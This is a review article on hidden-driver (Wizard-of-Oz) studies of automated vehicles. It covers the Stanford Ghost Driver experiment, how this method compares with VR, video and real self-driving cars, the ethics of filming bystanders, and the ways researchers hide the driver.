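# Hidden-driver studies of automated vehicles on public roads: disguise, validity and the filming of bystanders

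## What a hidden-driver study is and what it tries to find out

A hidden-driver study is an experiment in which researchers present an ordinary car as an automated vehicle while a concealed person drives it. An automated vehicle is one whose system does all the driving, at least for part of a trip. Researchers use this method to study how pedestrians, cyclists or passengers behave around automated vehicles when the kind they want to test is hard to borrow or does not yet exist. It is a type of Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a concealed person does what people believe a machine is doing. That person is called the wizard, and in a hidden-driver study the wizard sits in the car.

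### The Stanford study

The best-known example took place at Stanford University in winter 2015. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) asked how pedestrians and cyclists would deal with a car that had no visible driver. The team could not use a genuine prototype to find out, because Californian rules at the time required a human operator in the driver's seat of every automated test car, and passers-by might have taken that operator for the driver. Instead, the team hid its driver in a costume shaped like a car seat and disguised a Volkswagen e-Golf as an automated car, with roof sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

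Both test sites were on the campus. One was the exit of a car park, where departing cars cross a pavement and pedestrians have the right of way. The other was a traffic circle that fills with cyclists between lectures. The team worked from 11 am to 2 pm on three days within a 19-day period. They spent the first two days at the car park and the third at the circle, according to *Embodied Design Improvisation for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter from the same group (Sirkin, Baltodano and colleagues, 2016).

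A driver, a coordinator and three interviewers ran the study using two-way radios. At the car park, the coordinator watched the pavement and told the driver which way a pedestrian was walking, roughly how fast and how far away they were, and whether they were alone or in a group. The driver then timed the approach so that the car and the pedestrian reached the crossing at the same time. On the first day, the driver drove conservatively. On the second, the driver approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly started moving again just as the pedestrian was about to cross, to imitate an automated vehicle that detects pedestrians unreliably.

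The cameras recorded 67 people meeting the car, 49 at the car park and 18 at the circle. The interviewers questioned 30 people, most of whom had noticed the missing driver and believed the car drove itself. They did not try to stop the cyclists, who were riding too fast to be stopped safely.

Rothenbücher and colleagues called this a breaching experiment, a term they took from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. The experimenter breaks a rule so ordinary that nobody states it, and watches how people who don't know about the plan cope. When a social rule is broken, people tend to look around for someone else who finds the situation odd, try to repair it with a joke, or become embarrassed or angry. The rule at Stanford was that a moving car has a person behind the wheel. In the normal encounter the team had written out step by step, the pedestrian and car approach, the pedestrian looks at the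 driver, the driver looks back and shows whether he will give way, and then one waits while the other goes. The team expected the breach to show at the exchange of looks, which can't happen without a visible driver. People might then search for a driver, stare at the seat or try to talk to someone.

Some did search, but most just crossed, and the hesitation that the team saw came largely when the car started again after stopping. Only two people clearly walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it, both on the second day. The paper gives this as two of 67, the chapter as two of 49. The smaller base is better because the cyclists at the circle never faced that choice. The number of people who met the car on the second day would be better still, but neither publication gives it. The team also doesn't report any runs with the driver in plain view. Seven researchers watched the footage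 together and judged that people crossed "normally".

### From a calendar program to a car

The first wizards simulated language software. In the early 1980s J. F. Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University with support from IBM, was building a computer calendar that office workers could address in plain English. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes how people typed requests at a terminal while he secretly intercepted them from another room and supplied the answers. At first he simulated the whole system. Then, with 15 further participants, he stepped in only where the unfinished program failed, and he extended its vocabulary after each session. Finally he tested the program on six new people without intervening.

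The participants knew that an experimenter next door would be watching the printout, but not that he might be writing the replies. According to Kelley, none of them seriously doubted that a computer was working alone, despite occasional spelling mistakes.

Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, dates the name to around 1980 and recalls that a curtain hid him from view. Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, trace the idea itself to 1975, when researchers at Johns Hopkins spoke of an "experimenter in the loop" during work on the dissertation of Michael Kelly, a different person from J. F. Kelley. They also note that an IBM group presented a simulated "listening typewriter", with a hidden typist, in 1981, two years before the name appeared in print in J. F. Kelley's thesis. Later writers have confused the two men. Bengler, Omozik and Müller, in a chapter of *Understanding Human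 Behaviour in Complex Systems* (2020), edited by de Waard, Toffetti and colleagues, credit John F. Kelley with inventing the method in 1975.

The car industry first used the method for speech systems and in driving simulators. Bengler and his co-authors name a vehicle that Kiss and colleagues developed in 2006 as the first to simulate driver assistance in real traffic. At Volkswagen, Schmidt, Kiss and colleagues (2008), in *The Wizard on Wheels*, hid a second driver in the load compartment, who could take over some or all of the driving while the person in the driver's seat experienced an assistance system that did not exist. To check the imitation, they had 19 people judge both a lane-keeping system faked by the hidden driver and a working prototype. While the Volkswagen work studied people inside the car, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2015) at Stanford, in an earlier *Ghost driver* paper,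 proposed using a hidden driver to study how pedestrians and cyclists deal with driverless vehicles.

Part of the method's appeal was practical. In *Wizards of WoZ*, a workshop proposal by several of the field's regular practitioners, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019) observed that independent researchers rarely had access to automated vehicles, whereas a conventional car needs only minor cosmetic changes to pass for one.

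Moving the wizard from a terminal to a car changed the risks, however. Kelley's participants had come to a laboratory to try out a program, and if the wizard made a mistake, they saw a confusing line of text. A wizard at the wheel and the people in the road react to each other, and a mistake can injure someone. Kelley could also remove himself at the end and test whether the program worked without him. Researchers who imitate an automated vehicle often have no finished vehicle to replace the wizard. For this reason, Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues (2016) conceded in *Evaluating Interactions with Non-existing Automated Vehicles* that the validity of their own studies was difficult to prove.

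### Cues from the car and cues from the driver

Most hidden-driver studies aimed at pedestrians mainly try to find out what a person on the kerb uses to decide whether to cross. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Nottingham field study, distinguishes implicit cues, such as a vehicle's approach speed and the way it slows down, from explicit ones, such as eye contact and gestures. The driver of an ordinary car gives both kinds. An automated vehicle still speeds up and slows down, but it has no driver to make eye contact or gesture.

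If pedestrians depend on a driver's nod, designers of automated cars have to replace it. The usual proposal is an external human-machine interface (eHMI), a display of lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car that shows others what it is doing or will do. Such a display may add little if pedestrians mostly read the car's motion. Moore and colleagues describe researchers as divided on this point.

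The evidence on eye contact is mixed. Habibovic and colleagues had 13 pedestrians stand at the kerb while a car with a dummy steering wheel approached at 7 km/h. The pedestrians were less willing to cross when the apparent driver was talking on the phone or reading a newspaper, and calmer when the driver sought eye contact. But the car always approached at the same speed, so the experiment could show only that the driver's behaviour matters, not how much it matters compared with the car's motion. By contrast, the pedestrians studied by Rothenbücher and colleagues managed without any signal. The team suggested this might be because everyone has practice crossing in the dark, when they can't see the driver.

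The Nottingham study's results may explain why both findings can be true. Large and colleagues collected 64 survey responses and video of 520 pedestrians, and compared three external displays with a car that had none. Many pedestrians reported that they still relied on the car's movement to negotiate the crossing. They also wanted future automated vehicles to communicate explicitly, and the display showing a human face attracted more and longer glances than the others. The cues people use differ from the cues they would like, and a study that only interviews people, or only films them, will miss one or the other. In *I, AV*, the group's earlier report on five days of driving around the university campus, Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023) describe behaviour that a questionnaire would not have revealed: some pedestrians still gestured to the car, apparently to thank it, although no driver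 was visible.

### Who knows what, and who is on camera

The people around a hidden-driver car differ in how much they know and what they have agreed to. The wizard knows everything, and so does the spotter, a researcher at the roadside who tells the wizard who is approaching or interviews people afterwards. Stanford's coordinator and interviewers were spotters in this sense, and the coordinator also had to send away people who came too close or lingered too long.

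Recruited participants have agreed in advance to take part, whether or not anyone has told them that the car is staged. Habibovic and colleagues, for example, studied 13 pedestrians whom they approached directly at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They placed the pedestrians beside an imaginary zebra crossing on a dead-end campus street, a setting that the paper describes as real traffic, and told them to expect a vehicle but not that it might be automated. The pedestrians therefore knew they were in an experiment and were deceived about only one fact. The researchers could easily correct this afterwards, and their practice was to do so, for instance by e-mail.

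A bystander is anyone who meets the car, or appears in its footage, without having agreed beforehand. Bystanders whose reactions the researchers analyse are unwitting participants, as were all 67 people in the Stanford videos. The team told them nothing in advance, because a warning would have spoiled the reactions it wanted to see. Those who stopped for an interviewer learned the purpose of the study, but some hurried on without learning it. The team analysed every video segment but published images only of people who consented.

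Other bystanders are incidental, meaning that the cameras record them but nobody studies them. One of Stanford's four cameras was a 360-degree model on the roof of the car, and another filmed the whole scene from across the street. These cameras will record someone unlocking a bicycle on the far side of the road as readily as the pedestrian at the crossing. The argument for not informing participants does not apply to this person, because the researchers are not trying to observe their behaviour. No interviewer will come over to explain either, so any justification for filming them has to rest on other grounds.

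A passenger is a recruited participant who rides inside the car, and researchers can be open with passengers about the hidden driver. *The RRADS platform* (Baltodano, Sibi and colleagues, 2015) describes taking 35 people along public roads with the driver behind a partition. The consent form stated that a licensed driver was operating the vehicle, but several passengers who had not read it closely believed otherwise. Sirkin and colleagues reported that about 25% thought the system was fully autonomous. In other designs, researchers leave the hidden driver out of the briefing. *Wizard of Oz design for testing automated driving on public roads* (Streubel, 2020) describes this approach, in which researchers introduce the study to the person in the driver's seat as though the car were automated.

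### Disguise, transfer and fairness

A hidden-driver study has to meet three demands. The disguise has to be convincing. People have to behave around the test vehicle as they would around a real automated vehicle, a property researchers call ecological validity. The team also has to deal fairly with people who never agreed to take part. Doing better on one of these demands tends to make another harder to meet.

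Stanford's stickers and sensors drew attention to the car and helped convince people that it was automated. The team also trained its driver to accelerate in a way that would attract attention, since pedestrians absorbed in their phones would not notice that the driver's seat looked empty. But people may tolerate behaviour from a conspicuous university prototype that they would not accept from an everyday automated car. One interviewee admitted that a human driver who had behaved the same way would have provoked "a really negative reaction". The car also may not have moved as an automated one would, because a person was driving it and the team knew of no industry standard for automated driving that the driver could have copied.

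Recruiting everyone in advance would remove much of the unfairness but make the study less realistic. A volunteer who stands at an imaginary crossing and turns to the experimenter when it would feel uncomfortable to cross has no real reason to hurry, such as being late for a lecture. Large and colleagues defend field studies on the grounds that personal motives and the influence of other people waiting to cross are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

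Experiments can partly settle how much deception the method needs. *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard* (2024) reports a laboratory comparison in which participants either attended only to a simulated vehicle or watched a wizard with a remote control and imagined that the car was automated. Trust, acceptance and crossing behaviour were similar in both conditions. However, knowing about the wizard may affect how people respond to a simulated system error. Stanford's restart on the second day was an error of this kind. Openness about the driver might have harmed the study most at that moment, which was also when the car moved towards people who had not agreed to take part.

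## Choosing between a hidden driver, a simulation and a real automated vehicle

Researchers can study how people behave around automated vehicles by hiding a driver in an ordinary car. They can also build the street in virtual reality (VR), where participants wear a headset and can sometimes walk around, or show people videos of an approaching car. Or they can use a vehicle that really drives itself, either a research car that the team programs or a driverless taxi that a company runs and the team only watches.

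| Method | Control over the encounter | Physical risk | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | High | None | Low | Low | Exact | None needed |
| VR | High | Slight | Moderate | Low once the team has built the scene | Exact | None needed |
| Hidden driver | High on a closed road, low in traffic | A real car near people | High, but a human imitates the automation | High: car, trained driver, crew | Limited by the driver's skill | Usually about who is driving |
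| Programmed research car | High on a quiet road | A real car near people | High | High: car, software, backup driver | High | Little |
| Watching driverless taxis | None | None added by the team | Highest | Low | None | None |

The entries for the hidden driver vary because a team can take the car almost anywhere. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* used a closed section of road, where 24 recruited participants met both a supposedly automated car and a traditional one. *Predictors of cyclists and pedestrians behavior in interactions with turning automated vehicles* used a junction with traffic lights in Munich, where pedestrians and cyclists who knew nothing about the study crossed in front of the car as it turned. The Munich researchers could not choose their participants, but they observed people who were making real trips.

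### The same driving shown in four ways

A team could pick the cheapest method if all methods gave the same answers. Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020), in *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behavior*, tested whether they do by running the same experiment with a hidden driver, in VR, with videos of the hidden-driver car, and with videos of the VR scene. The hidden-driver version took place on a 100-metre test track, where the driver wore a seat costume and magnetic signs marked the BMW as an automated test vehicle.

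In every version, the participant stood at the roadside while a car approached from the left at up to 28.5 km/h. When the car was going to give way, it either braked gently from 40 metres away or braked hard from about 15 metres. When it was going to drive on, it either kept a constant speed or slowed to 13 km/h, as if to give way, and then accelerated again 7.4 metres from the participant. Each intention had a clear and a misleading version. Participants pressed a button when they realised what the car would do. The study used such strong contrasts because the timing of this press had not shown differences between well-rated driving styles in earlier studies. After each run, participants reported what they thought the car intended and whether they would have crossed at that moment. They also rated their own certainty, the car's driving and how critical the situation was.

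Thirty-four people took part with the hidden driver, 37 in VR and 46 with the videos. The team excluded three people from the hidden-driver group because they had not understood the task. The other 31 saw each driving pattern twice, for a total of 62 trials per pattern. The table gives the share of trials in which participants misread the car's intention.

| What the car did | Hidden driver | VR | Video of hidden-driver car | Video of VR scene |
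|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way, clearly | 0% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Gave way, misleadingly | 77% | 30% | 62% | 64% |
| Drove on, clearly | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Drove on, misleadingly | 71% | 41% | 32% | 28% |

The same driving patterns confused people with every method. In all four versions, participants also rated the misleading patterns as worse driving and more critical. A team that only needs to know which of two very different driving styles people misunderstand could use videos.

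The methods gave different estimates of how many people would be confused and how many would cross. When the car clearly gave way, participants understood it and said they would have crossed in 52% of the hidden-driver trials, 62% of the VR trials, and 67% and 85% of the trials with the two kinds of video. People facing the real car also decided sooner. Among those who read the car correctly, only one person in the hidden-driver version waited for it to stop or pass before pressing the button, compared with 20% in VR and 46% with videos of the hidden-driver car.

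The paper's conclusion that VR would underestimate the risk of a collision rests on very few people. When the car slowed misleadingly and then drove on, participants said they would have crossed in 14 of 62 hidden-driver trials (23%) and 6 of 37 VR trials (16%). Two more such answers in VR would have closed most of the gap. The groups also differed in age, with an average of 41 for the hidden-driver participants and 27 for the VR participants. The VR scene and the videos had no engine sound, and the simulated car had no signs marking it as automated.

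The way participants gave their responses also made a large difference. The VR participants did the task both by pressing the button and by walking across the virtual street. When the car drove on misleadingly, 15 of 37 misread it when using the button, but only two stepped out in front of it when walking. When the car clearly gave way, they typically pressed the button after 4.5 seconds but didn't start to cross until 7.2 seconds, so by the time they walked they had seen more of what the car was doing. The hidden-driver participants never crossed, for safety reasons. A VR study in which people walk may therefore reveal more about crossing than a hidden-driver study in which they press a button.

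A human driver also can't repeat a driving pattern exactly. Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility of Driving Profiles*, had already used the hidden-driver trials to examine how closely the driver followed the set patterns. According to the 2020 paper, a hidden driver is useful for comparing large differences in driving but not small ones.

A VR study is much easier to repeat than a hidden-driver study, even in other countries. Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler cite a VR study run in Germany, the United States and China. An external display helped German and American pedestrians recognise that the car was giving way, but did not help Chinese pedestrians. A hidden-driver version would need a car, a trained driver and a place to drive in each country.

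Comparing separately published studies is harder still. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on how pedestrians judge gaps in front of automated truck platoons, lists earlier findings that seem to contradict each other. In a 2021 VR experiment by Dommes and colleagues in Versailles, 60 participants hesitated in front of automated vehicles and took longer to cross. In a 2022 online questionnaire, 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. The differences in country, traffic situation or method could explain the contradiction.

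### Checking against real automation

Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler treated the hidden-driver results as the most realistic because that version came closest to real traffic. They had no automated vehicle to compare those results with, and they acknowledged that it would have been useful to add a programmable car following the same patterns.

Volkswagen had made a comparison of this kind in 2008, but for people inside the car. In the lane-keeping test by Schmidt and colleagues, the same users judged both the fake and the prototype, so differences between groups can't explain the result. Schmidt and colleagues also simulated an in-vehicle information system for 18 users and compared their evaluation with one of the real system. Even perfect agreement between evaluations of the fake and real systems would not show that pedestrians react to a hidden driver as they would to an automated vehicle,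 because someone in the driver's seat judges an assistance system by using it, while a pedestrian sees only a car approaching.

In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023) studied how pedestrians responded to a real self-driving car. The car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h on a quiet campus road at the University of Alcalá in Spain. It began to brake either 40 metres ("gentle" braking) or 20 metres ("aggressive" braking) from its stopping point. Satellite positioning triggered each type of braking at the same distance every time. In half of the main tests, a light strip on the front bumper shone red while the car was cruising and green once it slowed down. Thirty-two people took part in pairs, each once as a pedestrian and once as a passenger.

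The law and the team's safety rules required a backup driver at the wheel. The sun visor hid this person, but the participants knew that someone was there and would step in only to prevent imminent harm. This kept the driver's face out of sight without deceiving anyone about who was driving. The team did not tell participants that the car would always stop in the main tests, because they would then have felt no risk. It began with a run meant to suggest that the car might not stop.

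Participants reported more confidence that the car would stop when it braked gently and when the light strip was on. The light strip also led them to step into the car's lane while the car was further away, but only when it braked gently. When it braked aggressively, the strip raised their stated confidence, but they stepped out no earlier. Izquierdo and colleagues could detect this difference between stated confidence and behaviour because their participants actually walked in front of a moving car.

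Conditions in the experiment were still far from those on an ordinary street. Each pedestrian stood with their back to the crossing until a researcher told them to turn round and walk. The team had also explained the colours of the light strip beforehand, so the results don't show whether a stranger would understand them. After the tests, 24 of the 32 participants were more confident about dealing with an automated vehicle on foot, and only one was less confident. This suggests that repeated runs with a car that stops can change the attitude researchers are trying to measure. The team proposes repeating the study in VR, partly to include children and partly to measure how much the same people's behaviour differs there.

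### What driverless taxis have changed

When the Stanford team disguised its Volkswagen in 2015, it could not have studied how people on Californian streets behaved around cars with nobody at the wheel. Researchers can now do so from the pavement in several American cities. *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) reported on 1 September that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had reached 14 cities with the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa, ahead of its expansion abroad. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that these openings were gradual at first. By 14 October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported expansions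 in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. These figures cover only Waymo.

Several recent studies are relevant to how pedestrians and cyclists treat automated taxis, but none observed those encounters. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies test automated vehicles, but a survey records opinions, not behaviour. *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of people meeting robots in transit spaces and cites an earlier video study of self-driving cars in real traffic.

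Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, discuss a study in which Brown and colleagues used publicly available video recordings to examine how human drivers reacted to a real automated vehicle. They credit the study with realism but say that its focus on individual incidents does not allow systematic evaluation. A team could avoid some of this selectivity by filming every encounter at one busy crossing for several weeks, but it still could not choose how the automated vehicles behaved.

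Scarì and colleagues also object that hidden-driver studies do not expose people to the behaviour of actual automated vehicles. This objection is hard to answer in a city with driverless taxis. A team there that wants to know how pedestrians treat the taxis should watch the taxis, because a hidden driver would add deception and physical risk, and the pedestrians would be reacting to a human's driving. Watching real taxis still raises an ethical problem, since passers-by have not agreed to be filmed in that case either.

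A hidden driver remains useful when researchers need to change the car's equipment or the way it drives. Outside researchers can't fit an untested display to a company's taxis, and no operator is likely to let its taxis brake misleadingly at a crossing to test whether pedestrians step out. An ordinary car with a hidden driver allows both tests, although misleading braking would be dangerous around people who haven't agreed to take part. A programmed car like the one at Alcalá can also carry a new display, and it repeats its driving more exactly. But few independent researchers had access to an automated vehicle when Moore and colleagues wrote in 2019, and a taxi service open to passengers doesn't give researchers control of a car.

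The choice also depends on where the study takes place. The Munich study justified its hidden driver on the grounds that automated vehicles were still rare in urban traffic. A team can't learn how people in Munich behave by filming people in Los Angeles, who may pass a driverless taxi every day. To study how people react the first time they meet such a car, a team may now do better in a city without a driverless taxi service, where a hidden driver is one of the few ways to create the encounter. This reason for using a hidden driver will weaken as the services spread.

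### A decision procedure

A team can work through these questions in order and stop when one of them settles the method.

1. Is the question about how people behave around a service that already operates? If so, observe the service.
2. Could the test lead someone to step in front of a car that will not stop? If so, use VR or video.
3. Does the answer depend on small differences in speed, distance or timing? If so, use VR, then a programmed car if one is available.
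4. Is it enough to know which of several designs people understand best when they are paying attention? If so, use video or VR.
5. Does the answer depend on people having their own reasons to cross, or on their not knowing that they are in a study? If so, use a real automated vehicle if the team can get one that does what the question requires, and a hidden driver if it can't.

Suppose a team has designed a new external display in a city with no driverless taxis to observe. It wants to know whether pedestrians on their way to work notice the display on a car with no visible driver, and whether it affects how many of them wait. If the team has no automated vehicle of its own, a hidden driver suits this question. The car can drive cautiously and give way on every run, so the test does not require anyone to misjudge it. A metre or two of difference in braking distance would not undermine a comparison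 between display on and display off. The team should first use videos to test whether people understand the display and to discard bad designs. Videos can't show whether a hurried commuter would notice it, because someone watching a screen has little else to look at. On the road, the team should alternate runs with the display on and off, and include some with the driver in plain view, to separate the effect of the display from that of the apparently empty seat.

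Now suppose the team wants to know how early an automated car must start braking for pedestrians to realise it will give way, and is comparing distances of 40, 35 and 30 metres. The first two questions don't settle the choice, because no taxi company will brake on request and the car stops every time, but the third does. A car at 30 km/h covers five metres in 0.6 seconds, so a driver who brakes slightly late on some runs would obscure the difference the team wants to measure. The team should start in VR, with engine sound, and have participants walk across the street instead of pressing a button. It can then test the longest and shortest distances with a programmed car and recruited adults on a quiet road. The team can tell these participants exactly who or what is driving, and needs to withhold only when the car will brake and that it will always stop.

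## Hiding the driver with tinted glass, a seat costume or a false wheel

Researchers can hide the driver in three ways. They can darken or mirror the car's windows so that nobody sees in. They can leave the glass clear and dress the driver in a seat costume, so that the driver's seat looks empty. Or they can leave the driver visible but make this person look like a passenger, either by fitting a false steering wheel on the other side of the car or by moving the controls to the passenger seat.

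Seat costumes are the most common way to hide the driver. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 studies with a seat costume, three with a tinted windscreen, two with mirror film, one with a false wheel and one with a car controlled from the passenger seat.

| Disguise | From the front | From the side | In bright sun | At dusk | Wizard's view |
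|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark film on all front glass | Black windscreen | Black window | Hides well | Hides well unless something glows inside | Dim in every direction |
| Mirror film | Reflections | Reflections, if the film covers the side window | Hides very well | Fails if the cabin is brighter than the street | Dim through the film |
| Seat costume | Empty seat | Seat looks too thick, hands and legs may show | Sun may light the hands, or glare may hide the seat | Seat hard to make out | Through fabric |
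| False wheel | Fake driver or empty seat, beside an apparent passenger | Real controls may show | Glare may hide the fake driver | Fake driver hard to make out | Clear, but from the unusual side |
| Passenger-seat control | Fake driver beside an apparent passenger | Joystick may show | As for the false wheel | As for the false wheel | Clear, but from the passenger's side |

### How dark glass hides a driver

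An observer sees the driver by light that has entered the car, reflected off the driver and come out again. Visible light transmission is the share of visible light that a window lets through. If the light enters and leaves by the same window, it passes through the glass twice, so the share that gets through is the transmission squared, which is 49% for 70% glass and 4% for 20% glass. The driver looks out through the glass only once and so loses much less light.

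| Transmission of the glass | Light that reaches the wizard from outside | Light that reaches an observer from the wizard |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 49% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.06% |

Reflections off the outside of the window stay roughly constant as the glass gets darker. Ordinary glass reflects about 8% of the light that hits it head-on, and more at a slant. Suppose the driver's face would have a brightness of 100 in the open and the window reflects an equally bright pale wall, giving the reflection a brightness of about 8. Behind 70% glass, the face has a brightness of 49 and stands out clearly. Behind 20% glass, it drops to 4, half as bright as the reflection, and the observer mostly sees the wall. In a real car, the driver is usually harder to see because the roof shades the cabin and the glass often reflects bright sky.

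At dusk, the light on the driver's face and the reflections on the window fade together, so tint works about as well as before, except against light from inside the car. The glow of an instrument panel passes through the window only once, so 20% glass lets out a fifth of it, and the reflections that covered the driver at noon are gone. A wizard who drives at dusk behind tinted glass therefore has to switch off or cover every screen and lamp in the cabin.

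A clear windscreen undoes much of this, because light can enter by one window and leave by another. The share that gets out is the transmission of the first window multiplied by that of the second. If the windscreen transmits 75% of light and the side windows 20%, someone in front sees the driver by light that enters and leaves through the windscreen, at 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, as if the side windows had no film. Someone at the side sees light that came in through the windscreen and left by the side window, at 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, which is nearly four times the 0.04 for a car with dark glass all round. In the example with the pale wall, the face now has a brightness of 15 against a reflection of 8, so the driver is visible again.

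Darkening the rear windows with film still helps a little, because a person in front of the car may otherwise see the driver's head outlined against the bright rear window.

### What the law allows

Road law in many places limits tinting on the glass that a team would most like to darken. The table lists the minimum light transmission for ordinary cars.

| Place | Windscreen | Front side windows |
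|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, cars first used from April 1985 | 75% | 70% |
| Germany, under UN Regulation No. 43 | 70% | 70% |
| California | Tint only in a strip along the top | 70%, and any added film must be clear |
| Texas | Tint only in a strip along the top | 25% |

The British figures come from the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, California's from section 26708 of its Vehicle Code, and Texas's from section 547.613 of its Transportation Code. These limits can change, so a team should check the current text before buying window film.

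Under these rules, a team cannot hide a driver from people in front of the car with tint alone. Texas comes closest to letting a team hide the driver from people at the side. Light that enters and leaves through a side window that transmits 25% of light falls to 6% of its original intensity, but light that enters through a windscreen that transmits 75% and leaves through that side window falls only to 19%. In Britain and Germany, a team may darken little besides the glass behind the driver.

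A seat costume does not alter the glass, so the tint limits do not affect it. But the British regulations also require a driver to have a full view of the road and traffic ahead, and a team would have to show that a hidden driver looking through fabric has one. Moving the study to a campus does not necessarily avoid these rules, because the definition of a road in British traffic law includes any road to which the public has access.

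### Cars with blacked-out windscreens

In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2020) used the darkest film of these studies, which let through 2.5% of visible light. They covered the windows and windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ with it at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They then drove the car past a pedestrian crossing on the university's ring road between 9 and 11.30 in the morning, first without light signals and then with them. They report that the film concealed the driver and met the university's safety standards.

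The 2.5% film hides the driver almost completely from observers, but it also blocks 97.5% of the outside light from the wizard. In another experiment in the same paper, Chen and colleagues classed daylight of 1,000 to 10,000 lux as overcast. Through this film, a street lit at 1,000 lux looks about as bright as one lit at 25 lux, which is close to a well-lit street at night. A pedestrian in dark clothes who steps out from between parked cars would be hard to see, and the same film on the side windows dims the wizard's view of the door mirrors, so nobody should drive behind it at dusk.

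Film also hides the seat, so a pedestrian who looks at the windscreen cannot tell whether the car is empty and has to infer from other features that it drives itself. Only 45 of the 166 Waterloo pedestrians who crossed in front of the car looked directly at it. Most of the 15 people who filled in a questionnaire remembered the cameras or the lights. Chen and colleagues concluded that not everyone could recognise the car as automated.

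In *From Visions to Reality*, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig put blackout film on the windscreen and front side windows of a Mercedes van. On an enclosed test track, 43 recruited participants crossed in front of the van as it slowed from 30 km/h. The team told them that a technical supervisor was inside, out of sight, and would step in during an emergency. This story protects the disguise by giving participants an explanation for any shape they glimpse behind the glass. Only one participant did not believe that the van was automated. Berge and colleagues also count a 2023 study by Bindschädel, Weimann and Kiesel among those that used a tinted windscreen.

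Tinted glass may itself change how people react. Faas, Stange and Baumann (2021) had 65 pedestrians at a test site cross in front of a supposedly self-driving car with an attentive driver, a distracted driver or a tinted windscreen. When the car had no external display to show that it was driving itself, how safe people felt depended on which of these they saw. *Effects of Mode Distinction, User Visibility, and Vehicle Appearance on Mode Confusion*, an online video study by Colley, Hummler and Rukzio with 59 people in the United States, found that a windscreen that could turn dark confused pedestrians. Bazilinskyy also included blacked-out windows among the features to vary in a crowdsourced experiment in which people looked at approaching cars from a cyclist's position and decided whether to brake. A team that tints its car's windows to study a missing driver is therefore also studying the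 effect of dark glass, and should say so if the automated cars it has in mind will have clear windows.

### The seat costume

A seat costume disguises the driver as an empty car seat, so people can look into the car without seeing anyone there. Rothenbücher and colleagues took the idea from a prank video on YouTube. They shaped wire mesh to match the original seat, stiffened it with papier-mâché and pulled an ordinary seat cover over it. Around the head, they covered the mesh with only thin black fabric so that the driver could see out, including to the sides. The driver wore black clothes and gloves, reached through openings in the costume and held only the bottom of the steering wheel, where the dashboard and bonnet helped to hide the hands from people in front.

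The fabric panel works like tinted glass. The driver's face is in shade behind it and reflects little light, while the street outside is bright enough for the driver to see through the fabric. Low sun shining straight through the windscreen weakens the effect because it lights up the driver's face behind the fabric and the gloves on the wheel.

The seat costume is most convincing from in front and at some distance. The wizard sits between the real seat back and the wheel, so the false seat stands further forward than the passenger seat. Someone close to the side of the car can notice this difference, and may also see arms, legs or a hand moving on the wheel. A glove turning with the wheel spoils the illusion that the wheel is turning by itself. The risk of detection is greatest when the car has stopped and a curious pedestrian walks round to the side window.

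Holding the wheel low also limits how far and how fast the wizard can turn it. The Stanford driver was able to go round a traffic circle this way, but an emergency swerve would probably bring the hands into view. The wizard must never hesitate to swerve for fear of being seen. A stiff frame makes it harder to look over a shoulder, and a costume made only of cloth may show the head moving. Routes that need few lane changes and no reversing reduce both problems.

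### A false wheel and a newspaper

A false wheel lets the wizard, the person actually driving, sit in full view. For *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018), Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues used a right-hand-drive Volvo V40 in Gothenburg, where drivers normally sit on the left. They concealed the real wheel, fitted a dummy wheel on the left and put a fake driver behind it, so the wizard looked like a passenger. When the car was meant to be in manual mode, the fake driver appeared to steer and sought eye contact with pedestrians. In automated mode, the fake driver read a newspaper.

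This arrangement barely restricts the wizard's view, since the glass stays clear. But the wizard sits on the unusual side of the car, which is closer to the kerb and pedestrians but gives a worse view past a vehicle ahead. The disguise is weakest at the side window, through which a pedestrian could see the real controls. In the first experiment, the team therefore had participants turn their backs before the car drove past. In the second, participants were facing away from the road when it passed.

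The first experiment took place on the dead-end street at Chalmers that the group had used before. Nine pedestrians stood at the imaginary zebra crossing while the car approached at about 12 km/h and stopped some five metres away. A strip of lights above the windscreen showed whether the car was in automated mode, about to yield, waiting or about to start. When the lights were off, one of the nine said they would begin to cross before the car had stopped, compared with three when the lights were on.

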